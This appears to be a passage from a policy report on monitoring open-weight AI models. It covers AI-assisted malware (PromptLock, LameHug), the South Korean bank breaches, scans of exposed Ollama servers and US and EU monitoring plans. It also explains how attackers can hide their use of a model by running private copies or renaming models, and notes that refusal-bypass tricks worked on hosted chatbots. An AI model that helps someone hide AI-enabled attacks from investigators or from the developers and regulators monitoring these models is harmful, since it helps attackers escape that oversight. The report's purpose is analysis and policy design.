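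There is also some evidence of private copies. Genians, a South Korean security company, found several signs that the North Korean group Kimsuky had used and experimented with various AI tools, including language models run locally. Running a model locally is closer to the kind of use that outsiders can't see once weights are published. Still, evidence that a group has experimented with a local model doesn't show how much the group relies on it or whether its attacks have improved.

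### PromptLock and LameHug

In two cases from the summer of 2025, the malicious program itself contained a different kind of trace. In August, the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment). The program sent written instructions to OpenAI's newly released gpt-oss-20b and ran the code the model returned. ESET could identify the model because the program had to include the model's name in its requests.

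PromptLock turned out to be a university experiment. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues built the prototype to show that language models could carry out a complete attack without human help. The researchers uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware, where ESET found it. ESET learned of its origin two days after announcing the discovery.

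ESET's researchers had already suspected that PromptLock was a demonstration. In Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025), they say the NYU prototype "closely resembles" their samples, which supports their belief that nobody had deployed PromptLock in the wild. They still call it the first known AI-powered ransomware, which is a fair description of the program, but a monitor who had recorded it as criminal use of gpt-oss would have been wrong. The file correctly and legibly named the model but gave no reliable indication of who had written the program or why.

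In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported that malware called LameHug had been used in an attack on Ukrainian government bodies, and linked it with moderate confidence to the Russian group APT28. LameHug used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write its commands. Qwen's weights are public, but LameHug used a copy hosted by Hugging Face, so the malware contained a recognisable service address as well as the model's name.

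A company whose computers had no reason to contact an AI service could look for connections to that address, and Hugging Face could cut off the accounts involved. If the attackers had run the model on their own server, the victims would have seen a connection to an unfamiliar address, as with most malware, and there would have been no account to cut off.

Malware that uses an open-weight model cannot easily avoid connecting to another machine. The weights of gpt-oss-20b take up about 13 GB, and few attackers would try to put a file that large on a victim's computer and run it unnoticed, so they tend to host the model elsewhere and have the malware call it. The connection will become a less dependable trace as smaller models improve, because attackers could include a model of a few hundred megabytes in the malware itself.

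### What a private copy leaves behind

If the attacker in South Korea had downloaded a DeepSeek model and run it on private hardware, the banks' logs would have looked the same, because a bank sees the requests that reach it but not what wrote them. Neither a reseller nor DeepSeek would have had any prompts to search. If the attacker had rented chips to run the model, the cloud company would have known about the rental but would not normally have read the prompts.

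The attacker exposed the model by carelessly leaving the folders open, and ARTEX's settings would have shown a private copy just as plainly as a hosted one. If the attacker had closed the folders, investigators might still have identified a hosted model from the host's records, but they would not have had that option with a private copy.

Honest users of open-weight models are nearly as hard to observe as criminal ones. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 privately in July 2026, and outsiders know about it only because the company disclosed it. Many other companies must run open-weight models privately without announcing it, and criminals have strong reasons to keep their use hidden.

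| Case | Where the model ran | What identified it | What a careful private user would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean breaches | Probably a reseller's service | Settings and saved sessions in open folders | Nothing public |
| PromptLock | Wherever the program's user chose | The model's name in a file on VirusTotal | The same name, if someone obtains the file |
| LameHug | Hugging Face's hosted service | The model's name and the service's address in the malware | Perhaps a name, which the attacker can change |
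| GLM-5.2 at Hugging Face | Privately | The company's own disclosure | Nothing public |

Even a model name inside a program is easy to disguise. The owner of a private server decides what to call each model on it, so malware could request "assistant" and receive answers from a retrained DeepSeek model. An investigator who had only the malware would then know only that it used a language model. To identify the model, the investigator would need access to the server, or enough of its answers to compare with those of known models.

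### Scanning the internet for open servers

Researchers can also look for private copies directly by searching for the servers that run them. The largest such search was by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that continually scans the internet. In January 2026 they reported on 293 days of searching for servers running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware.

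Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. If the owner changes that setting and no firewall blocks outside requests, anyone on the internet can send it requests, including one for the list of installed models. A scanner can therefore find the server and learn the names of its models without breaking in.

SentinelLABS and Censys found about 175,000 exposed hosts in 130 countries. Models from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families were the most common. Nearly half the hosts advertised support for tools, which let a model take actions such as running code. At least 201 hosts, or about 0.1%, had instructions designed to switch off a model's safety behaviour. That count doesn't include hosts running models whose refusals had already been removed from the weights, since those models don't need such instructions.

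The scan is valuable because it records machines that people have set up to run a model, which download counts cannot do. But the number of hosts does not measure the number of users. A home computer whose internet address changes every week could appear as dozens of hosts over 293 days, while a university server with a thousand users appears as one.

Finding a server also does not identify the person using it. An open server accepts requests from strangers as well as its owner, so an attacker could use a small business's model while the business pays for the electricity. If investigators later traced an attack to that server, they would identify the model correctly but suspect the business instead of the attacker.

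To estimate what share of private use the scan can see, one would divide the number of exposed machines by the number of machines that run open-weight models at all:

visible share = E / M

Nobody has a good figure for M. If M were, hypothetically, two million, and all 175,000 hosts were separate machines exposed at the same time, the scan would have found just under 9% of M. If M were ten million, it would have found less than 2%. Both percentages overstate the share of private use that the scan detects, because the hosts were not all exposed at once and people also run models with programs other than Ollama, which the scan misses.

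The share of local models that Censys can find could be measured rather than guessed. A group of universities and companies could list every local model they run, and Censys could check how many it had found independently. The result would apply to those organisations but not to attackers, who take more trouble to hide. Censys would find none of the models run by people who keep Ollama's default setting, so staying hidden this way takes no skill.

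S2W searched for ARTEX in a similar way and found hundreds of servers running it around the world, according to 김 and 최. Many of these may belong to legitimate security testers. ARTEX had gained publicity in September by winning a Chinese competition for AI hacking and defence agents. The scan also doesn't show which model ARTEX is using on each server, so it can't be used to count DeepSeek users.

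After the breaches, ARTEX's developer added a ban on malicious use and later stopped updating the program. 유 (2026), in *'금융권 해킹 사용' 아르텍스 개발자 "프로그램 업데이트 중단"*, notes that the risk of further attacks remains because nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. Developers of open weights face the same problem. Existing copies of ARTEX can also switch to newer models as they come out, without an update from the developer.

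### Evidence about extremists

Researchers know even less about what violent extremists do with open-weight models. In 2024, West Point's Combating Terrorism Center published *Generating Terror*, an early experiment by Gabriel Weimann and colleagues. They sent several hosted chatbots requests that a terrorist might make, used various tricks to get around refusals, and succeeded about half the time.

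The experiment showed that safeguards on hosted products were weak at the time. Because the researchers only posed as extremists, it could not show how often real extremists make such requests, and it did not test whether the answers would have worked. An extremist who found the hosted products too restrictive could download a model with its refusals removed. The chatbot companies might then notice fewer suspicious requests and wrongly conclude that interest had fallen.

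Police may eventually find a private model on a suspect's computer. That would be good evidence of possession, and the chat history might show what the suspect asked it. But police examine a computer only after they suspect its owner, so some other signal must first lead them to that person.

### What an incident can show about an inability claim

Incidents usually come to light after the harm is done. S2W believes the attacker's ARTEX server had been running since early September 2026. The public learned of the breaches at the end of that month and of the models a week later. The investigation was quick, but the personal data had already been stolen and the weights could no longer be withheld. PromptLock came to light within weeks of gpt-oss's release only because the researchers who made it uploaded it.

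Known cases also come disproportionately from careless attackers. Suppose 100 attackers use open-weight models. Ninety are careless and each have a 10% chance of exposing the model, while the other ten are skilled and each have a 1% chance. On average, the careless attackers would produce 9 exposed cases and the skilled ones 0.1, so skilled attackers would be 10% of the total but only about 1% of the known cases. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the error is not in much doubt. We should expect the public record to show mostly careless attackers whether or not there are many skilled ones.

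Exposed servers are very weak evidence for checking an inability claim, which has to cover the best-funded attacker within the stated budget. Someone who leaves chat logs in an open folder is unlikely to have spent seven figures retraining a model.

Even a thoroughly documented attack seldom shows whether the model gave the attacker an ability they lacked. Let p₁ be the chance that this attacker succeeds with the model and p₀ the chance without it. What the model contributed is

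uplift = p₁ − p₀

A successful attack shows only that p₁ was above zero. If the attacker could have done the same work by hand, p₀ might have been nearly as high, and the model would mainly have saved time.

The evidence from South Korea is mixed on whether AI supplied skill the attacker lacked or only made the attacks faster. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told reporters that AI lets one person attack many targets in a very short time. President Lee Jae Myung went further, saying that AI has made hacking easy for people without specialised skills. But the CV in the attacker's files, if genuine, describes a university-educated security researcher, who may not have needed much help, and the suspected flaw was simple. Without AI, though, a person who could find such a flaw at one bank might not have had the patience to look for it at nine.

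Speed affects how much harm a model can do, but an inability claim is usually about whether the model reaches a particular level of skill. The bank breaches added little evidence about skill because GLM-5.3 had already written working attacks on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software in outside tests, which is harder than anything the breaches are known to have involved. Those tests had already raised L, the best score anyone has demonstrated, higher than the breaches could.

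Incidents reveal more about intent than download figures or counts of GitHub applications that use models without refusals. None of this evidence shows what share of people with a model will try to do damage with it, but three ARTEX or DeepSeek campaigns within a few months show that some criminals and spies are not waiting for better models. The House report on Chinese models used the bank breaches for a similar reason.

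An incident could still refute a claim that a model cannot do something, if the claim were specific enough. A developer might say that its model cannot take over a company network without expert help. If police then seized a server with a modified copy of that model and a complete log of that copy doing so for a novice, the claim would be false regardless of the model's benchmark scores. The log would have to record how much the person contributed, how much the modification cost, and whether another model had done the difficult part.

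One advantage of open weights here is that investigators can repeat the attack with the same weights. A laboratory could use the saved sessions to build a copy of the loan service, including its flaw, and ask people with little training to break into it, giving only half of them the model. The difference between the two groups' success rates would be an estimate of the uplift, at least for beginners and this kind of target.

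## Government plans to monitor open-weight models

Most of the evidence about published weights comes from researchers, security companies and journalists, who collect it for their own purposes. The United States and the European Union have each produced a plan for gathering such evidence systematically and acting on it. The American plan, from July 2024, advises the federal government. The European plan, from July 2025, is a code of practice for developers, and the law behind it allows fines.

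### NTIA's plan to monitor first

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024), an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them. It found the evidence on marginal risk insufficient either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently.

NTIA's *Recommendations* describes three steps: collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act if it crosses them. For each risk, the government would keep at least one early-warning indicator, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of possible responses. Some indicators are technical, such as how well AI agents can act on the outside world. Others concern society, such as how widely people have adopted a system or how easily they can buy the materials for a weapon.

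The main early warning comes from the capabilities of hosted models, which open-weight models tend to match later. NTIA calls this delay the "policymaking runway". NTIA also warns against judging models by size alone, because Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

The government could respond by banning the distribution of a class of models, allowing only hosted versions, or requiring hubs to keep restricted weights off their sites. It could also leave the weights unrestricted and instead restrict dangerous materials, improve filters against phishing emails, or make likely targets harder to attack.

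NTIA's *Appendix* works through one example, in which AI helps someone inside the country make a weapon. Evaluators would track how much training a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, from a doctorate down to none. They would also track where that person can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. Each measure has four levels, which gives a grid of 16 cells. If someone with a specialised master's degree could succeed with materials from a supplier under no legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials. The government could consider restricting models in 11 cells and would do nothing in three.

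NTIA says the grid only illustrates the method and does not suggest actual thresholds, which it left to specialists in each agency. The grid also treats all models alike, although the government's options depend heavily on where evaluators first find a capability. The government can still try to keep a capability found in a hosted model out of published weights, but if evaluators first find it in published weights, a restriction can only cover later models. NTIA accepts that it may be impossible to remove a capability completely once an open-weight model has it.

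### How long the runway is

A restriction arrives in time only if

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ < R

where t₁ is the time that evaluators need to find the ability in a hosted model, t₂ the time that the government needs to decide, t₃ the time before the rule takes effect, and R the runway. CAISI, the US testing centre, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems at hacking. If testing takes one month, the government has three months left for everything else. For comparison, the House committees needed seven months to examine three companies' use of Chinese models.

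The missing thresholds matter because a government that waits for an alarming result before debating what counts as alarming could run out of time to act. NTIA also leaves the legal questions open. It mentions the Export Administration Act and new legislation as possible sources of authority, and records the argument that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

Even a quick American decision could not have stopped Z.ai, a Chinese company, from publishing GLM-5.3. NTIA had written that the risks would persist if other capable countries did not adopt similar restrictions.

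Part of the plan is now in place. NTIA was counting on the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models before and after release. CAISI, its successor, tests both hosted and open-weight models, and its estimates of the gap between them indicate how much time the government has to prepare before open-weight models catch up. It is less clear whether any agency keeps the list of thresholds and responses, since such a list might not be public. Information about who uses the models was still poor in November 2026, when the House committees asked for better records of where companies' models come from.

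### What the EU's Code asks developers to monitor

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can show compliance with the extra duties by following the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Developers that don't sign the Code must show compliance by other adequate means. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter's text.

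Some models with public weights get lighter paperwork, but those with systemic risk keep all their duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The computing threshold may still leave out models that matter here. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible working rate for that chip, the total is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 30% of the threshold. Counting other work, such as generating training data, would raise the total. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

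Signatories commit to "appropriate post-market monitoring" and must take 11 example methods into account, but need not use them all. The table shows which methods a developer could use for private copies, where it has no usage logs.

| Method in the Code | Possible without usage logs? |
|---|---|
| Collect feedback from users | Partly; only from users who get in touch |
| Provide reporting channels, which may be anonymous | Yes |
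| Provide forms for reporting serious incidents | Yes, but the developer has no logs to check a report against |
| Pay people who find flaws (bug bounties) | Yes, but a fix reaches only those who install it |
| Set up community evaluations and public leaderboards | Yes; public weights make this easier |
| Talk frequently with people the model affects | Yes |
| Watch software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Yes |
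| Support outside scientific study of the model | Yes; public weights make this easier |
| Log and analyse inputs and outputs while protecting privacy, for example with watermarks | No logging; watermarks may survive in some outputs until users remove them |
| Collect information on breaches of the usage rules and resulting incidents | Partly; only breaches that come to light |
| Monitor what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning | Not applicable; the Code's example is limited to models without public weights |

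Seven of the 11 methods remain fully available, but they mostly reveal the activity of people who report problems, publish results or leave visible traces. A developer could use all seven and still learn nothing about a careful attacker with a private copy.

A developer that also hosts the model must monitor the hosted version. It must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already found safe. Publishing the weights can provide access to the most capable version, but normally not to the one with the fewest safeguards, because the released model still refuses some requests. If developers shared the low-safeguard versions from their own tests, outside laboratories would have a much better starting point than an abliterated copy from a model hub.

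### When the duties end

Under the Code's glossary, post-market monitoring lasts until the developer retires the model from the market. A developer that closed its download page might therefore argue that its duty to monitor had ended, even if thousands of people still had the weights. Its duty to track serious incidents seems to last longer, since that covers the model's "entire lifecycle", a phrase the glossary does not define. An inability claim has to hold for as long as anyone has a copy.

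The duty to protect a model's weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model with public weights, so one company's release can relax other companies' security duties.

A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Both periods begin when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may never happen if the incident involved a private copy. The full report should also include the inputs that led to the incident. A developer without logs would usually have to omit them, which the Code permits as long as the report notes the omission.

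### Conditions that would undo the safety argument

Before release, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies their decision to proceed. The report must state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and signatories must update it if one of those conditions occurs. Other grounds for an update include new tools, better test methods, and incidents involving the model or a similar one.

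This closely resembles attaching field indicators to a safety case. For gpt-oss, one condition could be an outside laboratory beating OpenAI's best biology score with a seven-figure budget. GLM-5.3's score rose sharply in Japan when the test settings changed, which would be a good reason to re-examine any safety argument based on the first result.

The public may never see the conditions. Developers publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive parts. A researcher who found evidence that one of the conditions had occurred might not recognize it as a condition. Publishing the conditions would be especially useful for open-weight models, because outsiders do most of the observing.

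The developer of a leading model must also update its report every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (such as access to tools) have not changed. A developer could claim this exception every time because the published file stays the same, but that would be a mistake for an inability claim, since C(B), the best score within an attacker's budget B, can still rise.

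### Duties of people who modify a model

The European Commission (2025) set out in its guidelines when someone who modifies a model takes on the duties of a developer. The change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modifier must have used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model:

computing for the modification > ⅓ × computing for the original

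If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

A modifier who crosses the threshold must document the changes and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier takes on the full safety duties, including evaluation, monitoring and incident reports. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications change the risk.

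By its own account, few modifications meet this threshold. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing. A third of the computing used to train gpt-oss-120b would be 700,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour, so the attacker OpenAI imagined could spend over a million dollars on retraining without reaching the threshold. In *Deep Ignorance*, the largest attempt to restore filtered biology knowledge would have needed about 600 times as much text to cross it.

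Anysphere, by contrast, says it used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the original, which is nine times the limit. If Anysphere offers Composer 2 in the EU, it probably counts as a developer there and has to document its modification, which would be hard to do without naming Kimi K2.5.

The amount of computing used is a sensible measure of how much work someone has put into a model but a poor measure of danger. The Commission calls the one-third rule indicative, so it could still treat a dangerous change as significant even if the change took little computing. However, the duties apply to people who supply a model in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. They may not cover an anonymous hobbyist, and they do not cover an attacker who does not share the model.

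If only modifications above the line are too large for the original developer to foresee, the developer should arguably foresee those below it. The Code similarly requires developers to match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in their own risk scenarios. Testing only a copy of the model with its refusals removed would fall well short of that requirement.

### What the Commission can do about a downloaded model

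The European Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For an evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model (European Commission, *Article 92*). If the model is open-weight, the experts can download the weights themselves, but they would still need the developer's help to see the training data or unpublished versions.

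Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that a company reduce a risk, restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall aims to take products already supplied out of use. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said publicly that the Commission could "even recall AI models".

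OpenAI could comply with a recall of a hosted model by switching it off. For gpt-oss, it could remove its own download page and ask hubs and users to delete their copies, but it could not force them to. The Commission could fine OpenAI for breaking its duties and pressure European businesses that openly use the model, but none of these measures would disable private copies.

The Commission also has limited resources. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff as of July 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after that cutoff, so the extension does not apply to it.

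### Whether monitoring is worth much without a recall

People who favour monitoring and people who favour restriction mostly disagree about a few quantities. Let p be the chance that a model proves dangerous after release, H the additional harm it would then do, and G the benefit of publishing it. Let e be the share of the harm that people can prevent by acting on what monitoring finds. Publishing and monitoring is better than holding the weights back if

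G > p(1 − e)H

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 5%, H is 100 and G is 4. If nobody can reduce the harm after release, e is zero and the expected harm is 5, which exceeds G, so the developer should hold the model back. If later action prevents 30% of the harm, the expected harm falls to 3.5, which is less than G, and releasing the model is worthwhile.

NTIA's case rests mainly on p and G. The agency argues that a ban would do real harm on the basis of weak evidence and would keep researchers from gathering better evidence. Openness does bring in more testers. The Japanese institute, for example, could correct its own misleading result on GLM-5.3 without asking Z.ai for anything.

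However, these testers measured the danger after everyone else had the weights. A developer can give outsiders deep access to a model while it is still hosted, as the Code expects its signatories to do, but the developer then chooses the testers and often sets the terms. For example, METR needed OpenAI's approval for the text of its gpt-oss review, whereas anyone can publish a test of public weights.

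Those who favour restriction argue that e is close to zero. An alarm is worthless if the government would do the same thing without it. The UK AI Security Institute gives this view some support. Among the techniques it surveyed for open-weight models, it names training-data curation and full-access audits as two of the most important, and it values the audits mainly as a guide to whether to release a model.

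But e is not zero, because some defences work against private copies. If testers find that a model can exploit a flaw in a widely used program, they can warn the program's maintainers. Once users install the fix, no copy of the model can exploit that flaw, wherever it runs. Companies can also harden their systems more generally. The South Korean banks could have fixed the suspected flaw in their side services without knowing anything about DeepSeek.

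In biology, the equivalent is controlling materials such as pathogen samples and laboratory equipment, which nobody can download. These controls are harder to extend quickly, and people cannot be patched like software, so the case for relying on action after release is weaker in biology than in hacking.

Holding back the next model can do much more than asking hubs to delist a published one, because copies of a delisted model usually survive elsewhere. Holding back doesn't reduce the harm from weights already published, but it stops the same developer from adding to that harm with a more capable release. The Code already commits signatories not to proceed while they judge a risk unacceptable. Holding back only works if other developers do it too, because an attacker can switch to whichever model is best.

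Developers can also run a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights, which the Code lists as a possible safety measure. Monitoring is useful during this stage because the company has logs and can still withdraw the model. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, but for only 11 days, while the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A hosted stage of a few months would sacrifice some of the benefit of openness, but it would leave time to test the model properly, warn the people who maintain vulnerable software, and decide whether to publish the weights at all.
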